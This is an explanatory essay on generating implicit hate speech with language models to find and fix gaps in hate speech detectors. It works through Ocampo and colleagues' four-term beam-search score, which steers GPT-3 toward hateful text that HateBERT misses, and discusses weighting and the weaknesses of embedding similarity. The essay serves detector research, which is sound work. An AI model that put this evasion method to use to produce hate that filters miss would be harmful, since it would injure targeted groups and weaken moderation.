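# Multi-objective generation of implicit hateful text: similarity, detector evasion and lexicon penalties

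## Implicit hate speech and the systems that filter it

Implicit hate speech disparages a protected group through implication, stereotype, irony or coded reference, without slurs or open abuse. Automatic filters catch it much less reliably than open abuse, probably in part because their training data contain very little of it. Researchers have tried to supply the missing examples by having language models write them. In the central work, *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully* (2023), Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata describe a program that builds a message word by word. It ranks each candidate word by four things together: how natural the word is in context, how low a hate speech classifier scores the message so far, what weight the word has in a word list, and how close the message stays to examples written by people. The three researchers used the output to find what the classifier misses and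 then to retrain it.

Which groups count as protected depends on whose rules one follows. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) takes its list from Meta's policy, which covers race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. Only attacks on people count, not criticism of a concept, an institution or an immigration policy.

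### Where explicit ends and implicit begins

A message is explicit hate speech when its words plainly express hostility to a protected group, most obviously when it uses slurs. In implicit hate speech, the reader has to infer the hostility. Restaurant complaints can show the same difference without hateful content. A diner who writes that the soup was disgusting is complaining explicitly. A diner who writes that the evening gave him a new respect for his own cooking is complaining implicitly, because no word in the sentence is negative and the reader has to infer the criticism of the restaurant.

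In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) defined implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages a person or group over a protected characteristic, such as race or gender. Most later work borrows this definition. They sorted such messages into six kinds: grievance on behalf of a supposedly wronged majority, incitement (which includes praise for hate groups), claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) object that this list has no single criterion, and they sort by figure of speech instead. Their objection is fair, since the list mixes ways of speaking, such as irony, with kinds of content, such as grievance.

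Neither scheme settles where implicit hate begins, as some cases show. One message from Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata presents same-sex attraction as a curable illness. It contains no slurs or swearing, but the annotators labelled it explicit because its literal meaning is hostile. Another, from the 2023 analysis of implicit and subtle messages, includes a racial slur in an indirect and outwardly modest remark about the law. The slur makes the message explicit, although a hurried reader could miss it. A third kind looks like a sincere question about whether a religion is peaceful. Taken literally, it asserts nothing, and the annotators called it implicit.

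Some messages also contain a listed word without being hateful. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs and were labelled by members of the communities concerned. The majority of annotators judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, meaning expressions of in-group pride or camaraderie. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which readers often can't tell from the text alone.

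How well people agree on the line between explicit and implicit hate depends a good deal on who they are. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues had four annotators with linguistic training label a pilot sample, and their agreement on this distinction reached a kappa of .793 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, reports a kappa of .69 on whether a tweet is hateful at all and only .51 on whether the hate is implicit. ElSherief and colleagues hired crowdworkers, and all three readers of a tweet gave it the same label in 45.6% of cases. Disagreement is not limited to implicit hate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports it on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a widely used dataset, much of it over whether a post is hateful or merely offensive.

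More troubling, to my eye at least as a matter of method, would be two careful teams drawing different lines, and this did happen.

Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues relabelled as explicit 317 of 617 messages that the *Latent Hatred* team had labelled implicit. They also changed 183 of 353 messages from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset, from implicit to explicit. More than half of what one group calls implicit may therefore be explicit to another, so scores on "implicit hate" from different datasets can't be compared without some care.

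### Four kinds of filter

A detector is any system that labels a text as hateful or not. The oldest and simplest is the lexicon, a list of weighted words. It matches words regardless of the sentence around them, so the diner's remark about his own cooking passes.

Encoder classifiers came next. BERT, the best-known encoder, reads a whole text and turns it into a set of numbers that reflect how its words relate to each other. Developers add a small layer on top and train it on labelled messages to output a probability for each label. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) explains that HateBERT is BERT trained further on more than a million posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned for hateful or offensive language. Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata set out to fool a version of HateBERT with three labels: not hateful, explicit and implicit.

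A guard model is a language model trained to apply a safety policy to text. According to Chance and Chang, Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with one or more of 14 hazard categories, while ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and returns the probability that the text violates it. WildGuard gives only yes-or-no answers. Newer guard models take more of their instructions in plain language. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that takes a question about a text and returns a single score, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts a custom policy and can write out its reasoning before the verdict.

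The last kind is a general-purpose model that has not been trained for moderation. The operator gives it a prompt containing the rules, or some past decisions, and asks for a verdict. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using about 3,000 words of policy from the social network Bluesky. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve such models for doubtful cases.

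Platforms are moving toward the last two kinds. Google's Perspective API, for years a standard service for scoring toxic comments, is being phased out, and Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board welcomes the change but warns that large language models also struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. HateBERT belongs to an older generation, so a message that evades it may or may not evade a current system.

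### Precision, recall, F1 and threshold

Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a text. Suppose a restaurant site has 1,000 reviews, 100 of which contain a complaint, and a detector scores all of them. Three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Reviews flagged | Real complaints among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
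|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 160 | 80 | .50 | .80 | .62 |
| .5 | 80 | 60 | .75 | .60 | .67 |
| .8 | 40 | 38 | .95 | .38 | .54 |

Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really are complaints. At a threshold of .5, that is 60 out of 80, and the other 20 are false alarms. Recall is the share of all complaints that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100. The remaining 40% is the miss rate. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that flags nothing would still classify 900 of the 1,000 reviews correctly.

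Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more harmless posts. In an extreme case, Majumdar and colleagues found that Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of .12 on a random sample of posts, so it flagged nothing wrongly but missed most of what it should have caught. Some developers set a limit on false alarms and then report recall. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), for instance, describes a guard model that catches 78.6% of harmful user requests while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. A miss rate reported without a false-alarm rate is not very informative, because a developer can lower it by flagging more.

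### Why anyone generates such text

Implicit hate is scarce in the data used to train detectors. ISHate, which Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues assembled from seven earlier datasets, has 20,381 training messages. Of these, 12,508 are not hateful, 7,007 are explicitly hateful and 866, about 4%, are implicitly hateful. On the test set, HateBERT scores an F1 of .899 on non-hateful messages, .827 on explicit hate and .529 on implicit hate.

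The last figure is for a version of HateBERT trained with extra data. Ocampo and colleagues had added 23,957 altered copies and other artificial examples of implicit messages to the training set. Without them, HateBERT scored .412. The plain version found about 71 of the 186 implicit messages in the test set, and the version with extra data found about 104.

Using three labels also widens the gap between implicit and explicit hate. An implicit message that HateBERT labels explicit counts as an error, even though a moderator would have removed it either way. When the researchers used only two labels, hateful and not hateful, the F1 was .670 for implicit hate and .850 for explicit. That gap is still large, but it is about two fifths smaller than the gap with three labels because confusing the two kinds of hate no longer counts as an error.

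Implicit hate speech is scarce in datasets largely because nearly all of them began with a keyword search, which mostly turns up explicit messages. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues instead gathered 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups. They kept tweets with terms typical of each ideology, then used a classifier and two word lists to remove those that looked explicit. Of the remaining tweets, crowdworkers labelled 4,909 as implicit hate, 13,291 as not hateful, and 933 as explicit hate despite the filtering. A BERT classifier trained on the data separated implicit hate from non-hateful tweets with an F1 of .689, compared with .644 for the best of the simpler word-based models.

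That is a lot of work for fewer than 5,000 messages. A trained ISHate annotator also needs about 30 seconds to read an explicit message and well over a minute to read an implicit or subtle one. This may be why research has favoured the easier problem of explicit hate. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 30.4% dealt fully with implicit hate.

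It takes less effort to alter existing messages, for example by swapping synonyms or translating a text into Russian and back. But even after such additions to ISHate raised the share of implicit messages in the training set from 4% to 56%, HateBERT scored only .529. This suggests that a shortage of examples was only part of the problem. Thousands of altered copies of the same few hundred messages add little variety, and some implicit messages depend on context that no amount of training text will supply. The ISHate annotators marked nearly half of the implicit messages as relying on context.

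New messages would add variety, and at first people wrote them. Dinan and colleagues (2019) used a scheme called "build it, break it, fix it", in which developers train a classifier, people try to write abusive messages that it misses, and the developers retrain it on those messages. The cycle then repeats. Vidgen and colleagues (2021) applied a similar scheme to hate speech. The messages are varied and expose real weaknesses, but each needs a skilled writer and then someone to check it.

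Researchers began using language models to reduce the amount of text people had to write. In an early attempt that went badly, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write 200 implicit messages for ISHate, but only 82 still counted as implicit after human review. HateBERT's F1 barely changed, from .412 to .419 before the review and .414 after it. ToxiGen (2022) used the larger GPT-3 to produce 274,000 toxic and harmless statements, and Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata built on its method the following year. People still had to decide whether each generated message was implicit hate.

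### How a language model writes a message

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities.

A language model's output depends on the text it is given. If that text contains five veiled complaints about restaurants, the most probable continuation is a sixth in the same manner, and the model doesn't need retraining to produce it. Researchers call this prompting with examples. In the hate speech work, the seed examples, which are the human-written messages the model imitates, come from datasets such as ISHate.

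The program also needs a rule for picking words. Taking the most probable word each time is simple, but it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose that after "The soup was" the model gives "hot" a probability of .5 and "cold" .3. The most probable word after "hot" has a probability of .4, and the most probable word after "cold" has .9. The pair starting with "hot" then has a probability of .5 × .4 = .20, and the pair starting with "cold" has .3 × .9 = .27.

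Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several unfinished texts, or beams, at once. At each step it extends every beam with the most likely next words, ranks the results and keeps the best few. With two beams, "hot" and "cold" both survive the first step, and the program finds the better pair at the second. Beam search can still miss a good text if its opening ranks too low to be kept. The ranking can also combine probability with other numbers, such as a detector's score for the unfinished text, which changes which beams survive.

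## How the combined score chooses each word

Ocampo and colleagues build each message in four stages. They first give the language model, a version of GPT-3, a short instruction and a few seed examples. A beam search then extends the text word by word, ranking the candidates at each step by the combined score. Once the message is complete, a target function scores how well it evades the detector as 1 minus the probability that HateBERT assigns to the label "implicit hate". Finally, simple filters discard unfinished messages, messages of fewer than five tokens and messages with characters outside the basic English set.

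None of these stages checks whether a message is hateful. A friendly remark about the weather would score very well on the target function, because HateBERT would correctly give it a low probability of implicit hate. The researchers list the resulting need for human review as a limitation of their method.

Ocampo and colleagues took the idea of putting a detector inside the search from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). Older versions of constrained beam search used hard rules that force a word into the text or keep it out. *ToxiGen* used a soft constraint instead. It added the logarithm of a detector's probability to the logarithm of the language model's, so a word with a poor detector score ranks lower but can still be chosen if the language model gives it a high enough probability. *ToxiGen* also ran the method in reverse, starting from harmless examples and favouring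 words that raised the toxicity score, which produced harmless statements that detectors wrongly flag. Ocampo and colleagues kept only the search for hateful text that detectors miss, and added two terms, one for the lexicon and one for similarity.

### The four terms

For each candidate word *w*, the program computes:

score(*w*) = λ₁ log *p*(*w*) + λ₂ log(1 − *q*(*w*)) + λ₃ log *F*(*w*) + λ₄ log *s*(*w*)

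| Symbol | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(*w*) | Fluency: the language model's probability that *w* comes next | The new word, given everything before it |
| *q*(*w*) | The detector's probability that the text, with *w* added, is implicit hate | The whole message so far |
| *F*(*w*) | The lexicon weight of *w*, from 0 to 1, higher for words more typical of implicit than of explicit hate | The new word alone |
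| *s*(*w*) | Similarity in meaning between the text, with *w* added, and the average of the seed examples, at most 1 | The whole message so far |
| λ₁ to λ₄ | The weights of the four terms | Fixed before the search starts |

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of any number between 0 and 1 is negative, so each term acts as a penalty. A factor of 0.5 subtracts 0.69 from the score, a factor of 0.1 subtracts 2.30, and each further tenfold drop subtracts another 2.30.

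In the detector term, 1 − *q* is the probability that the text is either not hateful or explicitly hateful, because HateBERT chooses between three labels. A message full of slurs could therefore score well on this term if HateBERT confidently labelled it explicit. The lexicon term works against this by marking down words typical of explicit hate.

Two of the terms also have to assess unfinished messages. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, point out that a classifier used to steer text word by word needs training on partial texts, whereas most classifiers learn from complete ones. Their own method avoids this problem by starting from a full-length sentence, changing one word at a time, and scoring the whole sentence after each change. Ocampo and colleagues used a HateBERT trained on complete messages, so its scores for the first few words of a message are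 probably unreliable.

### From a sum to a product

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers themselves. Raising *e* to the power of each side of the formula gives:

*e*^score = *p*^λ₁ × (1 − *q*)^λ₂ × *F*^λ₃ × *s*^λ₄

This step doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the word with the highest sum also has the highest product. Ocampo and colleagues set all four weights to 0.5, which makes the right-hand side the square root of *p* × (1 − *q*) × *F* × *s*. Taking the square root doesn't change the order either, so the highest-scoring word is the one with the largest product of these four numbers.

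Suppose a program is writing veiled complaints about restaurants. The detector flags complaints, the lexicon weights words typical of veiled complaints more heavily than words typical of open ones, and the seed examples are veiled complaints by real diners. The text so far is "We left the restaurant", and the candidates for the next word are "disgusted", "hungry" and "together". The numbers below are invented, and each row multiplies in one more factor.

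| Factor added | "disgusted" | "hungry" | "together" | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | .50 | .20 | .10 | "disgusted" |
| Chance of passing the detector | × .10 = .050 | × .40 = .080 | × .90 = .090 | "together" |
| Lexicon weight | × .20 = .010 | × .60 = .048 | × .50 = .045 | "hungry" |
| Similarity | × .60 = .006 | × .60 = .029 | × .20 = .009 | "hungry" |

If the program chooses words by fluency alone, it writes an open complaint, which the detector would catch. Adding the detector's score makes it choose "together", which passes easily because the resulting text isn't a complaint. Steering by a detector has this basic weakness because harmless text is the most certain to pass.

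The lexicon weights give "hungry" a narrow lead. If the weight of "together" had been .54 instead of .50, its product would have been .049 and it would have stayed ahead. Similarity then widens the gap, because "We left the restaurant together" has little in common with the seed examples. After the last row, "hungry" leads by a factor of about 3.2.

### How one low factor rules out a word

When the factors are multiplied, a single very low one can give a low score to a candidate that does well on everything else. For example, a fourth word, "spoon", has a .95 chance of passing the detector, a lexicon weight of .90 and a similarity of .50, but its fluency is only .01 because "We left the restaurant spoon" is not English. A program that averaged the factors would choose "spoon", since its average is .59, compared with .45 for "hungry". Its product is only .004, lower than that of any other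 candidate.

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) studies this way of combining models. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities from several models, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each model can be fairly crude, as long as the models make different errors. In one of Hinton's examples, one model of English checks that the tenses agree and another checks that the verb agrees with its subject. A sentence needs a reasonable probability under both. Averaging the probabilities gives a much weaker check, because a high probability from one model can offset a low one from another.

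The combined score fits this description even though only two of its factors are probabilities. Hinton notes that a factor need only be positive, so a lexicon weight or a similarity can also serve as one.

Many systems for steering text have the same structure, most of them with benign aims. *Mix and Match* adds up weighted scores for fluency, a desired attribute such as positive sentiment, and closeness to an original sentence. It also uses a word list for the task of replacing passive verbs such as "wish" with more active ones such as "pursue". *DExperts* (2021) takes a language model's scores for the next word, adds those of a second model trained on desirable text, and subtracts those of a third trained on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. In terms of probabilities, it multiplies by the second model's and divides by the third's. Nearly the same arithmetic can steer a model toward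 abuse that a detector will miss.

The formula as Ocampo and colleagues print it can violate Hinton's condition that every factor be positive. They give a word that is missing from the lexicon a weight of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no unlisted word could be chosen, however natural it was. Their similarity measure can also be zero or negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Their paper doesn't explain how the program handles either case. Programmers commonly replace zeros with a small number, and anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to know which one. If the lexicon factor has a weight of 0.5, replacing 0 with .0001 divides an unlisted word's product by 100, and replacing it with .00000001 divides it by 10,000.

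### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Choosing a word by several criteria at once is a small case of multi-objective optimisation, which deals with conflicting goals. The field's central idea is efficiency. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls an option Pareto-efficient if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. "Disgusted", "hungry" and "together" are all efficient. A word with a fluency of .15, a .30 chance of passing, a lexicon weight of .50 and a similarity of .50 would be inefficient, because "hungry" is better on all four. Efficiency is an easy standard to meet, though, and "spoon" meets it simply by having the highest lexicon weight.

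A weighted sum with positive weights always picks an efficient option, a standard theorem that *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates. However, it never picks some efficient options, whatever the weights.

Two factors, fluency and the detector, are enough to show this. With equal weights, "together" beats "hungry" by .090 to .080. "Hungry" wins if the fluency weight is between about 1.2 and 1.5 times the detector weight. But if its chance of passing the detector drops from .40 to .30, no weights will select it. It is still efficient, since it is more natural than "together" and more likely to pass than "disgusted", but any fluency weight high enough for it to beat "together" makes "disgusted" win. Some choice of weights can select "hungry" only if its chance of passing is above about .35.

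The logarithms help here. If the program added the raw numbers instead, "hungry" could not win on these two factors even at its original .40. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that transformations which preserve the order of the scores, as a logarithm does, leave the set of efficient options unchanged. They can still change which of those options a weighted sum can reach.

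Economists call the product form the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each quantity has its own exponent. In *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024) prove that maximising this function with suitable exponents can reach any efficient option. Their proof assumes that the problem is convex, which roughly means that blending two options gives a result at least as good as the corresponding blend of their scores. The guarantee doesn't carry over to choosing words, because two words such as "disgusted" and "together" can't be blended into an option halfway between them.

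This probably doesn't matter much in practice, though it is hard to say. In the two-factor example, "hungry" at .30 still comes second under equal weights, so a beam search that keeps two or more texts would keep it. Adding the lexicon and similarity terms puts it first again. Still, the search passes over some compromises, so the detector may miss a kind of message that never appears in the output.

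### Equal weights and unequal influence

Ocampo and colleagues set all four weights to 0.5, which they describe as "giving the same relevance to each constraint". The relevance is equal only in the sense that doubling one factor exactly makes up for halving another. But how often a factor decides which candidate wins depends on how much its logarithm varies from one candidate to the next.

The overall size of the weights doesn't affect the ranking either. Setting every weight to 0.5, 1 or 10 gives the same ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Only the ratios between the weights affect it. The overall size would matter if the program drew words at random in proportion to their products. In the restaurant example, "hungry" would then come up about 66% of the time with weights of 1 and 50% with weights of 0.5. Ocampo and colleagues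 mention both beam search and top-*k* decoding, which normally means a random draw from the best few candidates, so the size of their weights may have had some effect.

The three candidates' chances of passing the detector differ by a factor of 9 at most, their fluencies by a factor of 5, and their lexicon weights and similarities by a factor of 3 each. Because log 9 is twice log 3, the detector term has twice the range of the lexicon term, although both have the same weight.

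In a real search the differences could be much larger. A language model might give one plausible word a probability of .5 and another .0005, a ratio of 1,000. Similarity varies far less because adding one word seldom changes a text's meaning much. If it ranges from .50 to .55 across the candidates, the fluency term varies about 70 times as much as the similarity term. Similarity would then affect the choice only between words with nearly equal fluency scores, and its influence would tend to shrink as the message got longer.

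The influence of the detector term changes as the message develops. It has little effect while *q*, the detector's probability of implicit hate, is low, but can outweigh all the other terms when *q* is close to 1. A word that raises *q* from .01 to .10 lowers the factor 1 − *q* only from .99 to .90. An equal increase, from .90 to .99, cuts the factor tenfold, from .10 to .01.

People who design rankings have run into the same trouble. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and all three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final score. (The paper gives under 2% for each of the others, which looks like a slip, since the three shares should add up to 100%.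 The correct figure is 11% each.)

Putting all three scores on a common scale doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. Suppose they now have the same variance, but people who teach well also tend to be good at administration, with a correlation of .7. Paruolo and colleagues calculate that teaching and administration are then each almost three times as important as publications. In six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two well-known university rankings, they found that the stated weights rarely matched each component's actual influence. In most cases, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights could achieve the intended balance.

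The terms of the combined score are also very likely correlated. Fluency and similarity should tend to favour the same words, because seed examples in the prompt make similar text more probable. Their combined effect would then be larger than their weights suggest. The lexicon and detector terms may often conflict, because the lexicon term rewards words typical of implicit hate and the detector term penalises text that resembles it. In those cases they would partly cancel out.

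The same thing happens when developers train a model on several rewards, or scores for different qualities of its output. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes a speech generator trained to sound clear and to resemble a given speaker. When the developers added the two rewards without rescaling them, clarity improved faster and resemblance more slowly than when they randomly assigned rewards to prompts. They attributed this to the wider spread of the clarity scores, and they favour dividing each reward by its own spread before adding. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes the same kind of rescaling for training language models, so that a reward with little variation still affects training.

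Ocampo and colleagues did not rescale their terms or report results for other weights. They chose a weight of 0.5 based on pilot runs and on ToxiGen, where Hartvigsen and colleagues had also used 0.5 for both terms. In their experiments, they add the terms one at a time and compare the output. This measures a term's effect only at that weight, and given how much its scores varied between candidate words. If similarity turned out to contribute little, staying close to the seed examples might be unimportant, or the competing words might merely have had nearly the same similarity scores.

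## Keeping the output close to the seed examples

The seed examples affect a message through both the prompt and the similarity term. The prompt changes which words the model is likely to generate, while the similarity term can only reorder the model's candidate words.

### Seeds in the prompt

Ocampo and colleagues first tested the prompt without the detector, lexicon and similarity terms. Each prompt held five seeds from ISHate. In one condition all five disparaged the same group, and in the other the researchers drew them regardless of group. GPT-3 wrote 140 messages per condition, and the ISHate annotators judged which were implicit hate. The researchers then repeated the comparison with two other versions of the instruction that precedes the seeds.

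| Instruction | Implicit hate, one-group seeds | Implicit hate, mixed seeds | Similarity to seeds, one-group | Similarity to seeds, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 72.7% | 17.0% | .491 | .331 |
| Short label | 71.0% | 16.3% | .475 | .323 |
| None | 73.4% | 19.6% | .488 | .344 |

With 140 messages, a share near 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the differences between instructions could easily be chance. The gap between one-group and mixed seeds is too large to be easily explained that way. Two of the instructions name the target group, which might have given the one-group prompts an advantage, but the gap is about as wide in the last row, where the prompts have no instruction.

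Most of the failures with mixed seeds were neutral messages or open abuse with swear words. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that seeds about a single group trigger a particular bias that GPT-3 has learned about that group. A simpler explanation is that five messages about one group tend to share a subject, a vocabulary and sometimes a stereotype, which gives the model a clear pattern to continue. Five veiled complaints about slow restaurants would probably also work better than five about different kinds of business, and a bias against restaurants wouldn't be the reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

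With the full combined score, the share of implicit messages rose quickly as the number of seed examples increased from one to ten, then stayed flat at 20, 30, 40 and 50.

Even ten seed examples can be hard to find. The ISHate training set has 100 implicit messages about Muslims but only 33 about women and 26 about Asian people, so repeated prompts about the smaller groups have to reuse the same few messages. Ocampo and colleagues name this dependence on real examples as the main limitation of their method. For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues added the best of the model's own outputs to the few examples they had collected, until they had 20 to 50 per group. The model was therefore partly imitating machine-written text, and any lack of variety in the early batches could have carried over into the later ones.

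### From several seeds to one target

The similarity term relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that related texts get similar lists. Ocampo and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that produces 384 numbers per text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Embed each of the *n* seeds.
2. Average the embeddings, position by position, to get a single list *m*.
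3. For each candidate word, embed the whole message so far with that word added, to get a list *x*.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between *x* and *m*.

The cosine is (*x* · *m*) ÷ (‖*x*‖ × ‖*m*‖). The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths as vectors means that only their directions count. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This value is the *s*(*w*) in the combined score.

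This model's embeddings all have length 1, so the cosine between *x* and the average seed equals the average of the cosines between *x* and each seed, divided by ‖*m*‖. Since ‖*m*‖ is the same for every candidate, the program in effect ranks candidates by their average similarity to the seeds. For example, a text with a cosine of .90 to one seed and .10 to the other four scores the same as a text with .26 to all five.

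Averaging the seed embeddings can produce a target that isn't close to any of the seeds. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a review concerns food, service and price, and each of three seed reviews contained a complaint about only one of these. Their embeddings would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with an average of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each seed has a cosine of only .58 with that average, while a review that covers all three subjects equally has a cosine of 1.00 and so scores higher than any of the seeds. It would score 1.00 even if it praised the food, service and prices, because none of the three numbers measures whether the diner was pleased.

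The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, though they are less tidy. If five seeds have an average cosine of .60 with each other, a typical seed has a cosine of about .82 with their average. If the seeds' average cosine with each other is only .10, that figure drops to about .53. Ocampo and colleagues used the similarity term only with seeds about a single group, where the problem should be milder.

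Another risk with very similar seeds is that the model copies one of them. In the example with a cosine of .60 between seeds, a word-for-word copy of one seed would score about .82 on similarity, while the outputs of the full method averaged about .51. A copy would probably also score well on fluency, since the same sentence is in the prompt, and only a detector that catches the original would lower its score. Hartvigsen and colleagues limited copying by choosing only tokens that did not appear in the prompt. Ocampo and colleagues describe no such rule and don't report how many of their messages were near-copies, although an average of .51 suggests that exact copies were not common.

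### Topic, wording and stance

A high cosine means that the embedding model represents two texts as related, and what counts as related depends on how its developers trained it. Hugging Face's documentation page *all MiniLM L6 v2* lists more than a billion training pairs, about 726 million of them from Reddit comments. The model was trained to match each text with its partner. In the Reddit data, a pair is a comment and a reply, so a reply counts as a match whether it agrees or disagrees. The model may well place a rebuttal close to the message it rebuts.

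Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, report that sentence embeddings generally group texts well by topic but are poor at separating opposing views on it. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, tested MPNet, a larger relative of the model that Ocampo and colleagues used. With MPNet, "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of .81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only .78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

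In longer texts, reversing the meaning can barely lower the cosine similarity with the original. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a sentence of about 40 words on scholarship funding gives a cosine of .98 with the original, while adding "very well" gives .96. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working safety check that raises an alarm if the cosine between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below .60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one with a cosine of .96 that turned an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it.

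*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) has the most direct test of whether embedding models respond more to opinion or to wording. GPT-4o rewrote each of 875 opinions that people had written in surveys and online deliberations twice, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in much the same words. An embedding model passes if it places the rewrite with the same opinion closer to the original. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

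| Embedding model | Correct before further training | Correct after training on similar triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% | 32.8% |

Three of the four do far worse than guessing because the rewrites deliberately make wording and opinion conflict. In ordinary text, similar wording often goes with similar opinions. Blair and colleagues sorted the statements people had voted on by how close they were to each voter's own writing, and approval was roughly 15 to 20 points higher in the closest fifth than in the most distant fifth. So cosine similarity carries some information about stance, though much of it probably comes from shared vocabulary.

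Frias found something similar with a fairer comparison, in which paraphrases and reversals shared the same number of words with the original. The two best of nine set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type per task, but the result suggests that good embeddings record stance and that word overlap usually masks it.

Newer embedding models accept an instruction specifying what to focus on. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of American posts about immigration, gives an example of two posts with opposite stances that an ordinary model rates as similar and an instructed model separates. Instructions don't seem to separate stances reliably, though. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed models to find arguments for or against a claim, and 39.7% of what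 Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned was on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a second model that reads the claim and the argument together reduced this only to 38.5%.

Further training helped much more, cutting the wrong-side share to 2%. But on another test set, it also raised the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Truong and colleagues also trained MPNet on negated sentences, which lowered the cosine for the "hoax" sentence from .81 to .39. On a search test built around negation, the retrained model ranked both documents correctly for 40.6% of query pairs, compared with 8.1% for the original model and 25% expected from guessing.

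The similarity term may still be useful, because nobody wrote the candidate messages to trick it, and a friendly continuation is already fairly unlikely when all the seeds are hostile. But the detector term favours harmless text, and the similarity term is poorly suited to counter this when that text stays on topic. If the seeds complain about long waits, "We waited an hour and it was worth every minute" is fluent, close to the seeds and certain to pass a complaint detector. The equivalent in hate speech data is a message that objects to prejudice, often by repeating the words it objects to. ElSherief and colleagues told their annotators that pointing out racism is not hate speech, but cosine similarity can easily miss that distinction.

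The results for individual groups show the same pattern, but only weakly. With the full method, the group with the second-lowest similarity to the seeds (.450) had the second-highest share of implicit hate (89.4%), while the group with the lowest share (64.3%) had the median similarity (.535). The correlation across all seven groups is only about .2, and with roughly 20 messages per group, the true correlation could just as well be zero.

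Researchers who want embeddings to measure stance usually provide contrasting examples. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) averaged the embeddings of texts for and against a position separately, then classified each new text by which average it was closer to. It also instructed the embedding models to focus on stance. Ocampo and colleagues used one average and no instruction, so their term could measure a message's distance from the hateful seeds but not whether the message was closer to those seeds than to a reply condemning them.

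### Entailment as a stricter check

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike cosine similarity, its output depends on the order of the texts and has a separate category for contradiction. For example, "The soup was cold" contradicts "The soup was hot", even though the sentences differ by only one word.

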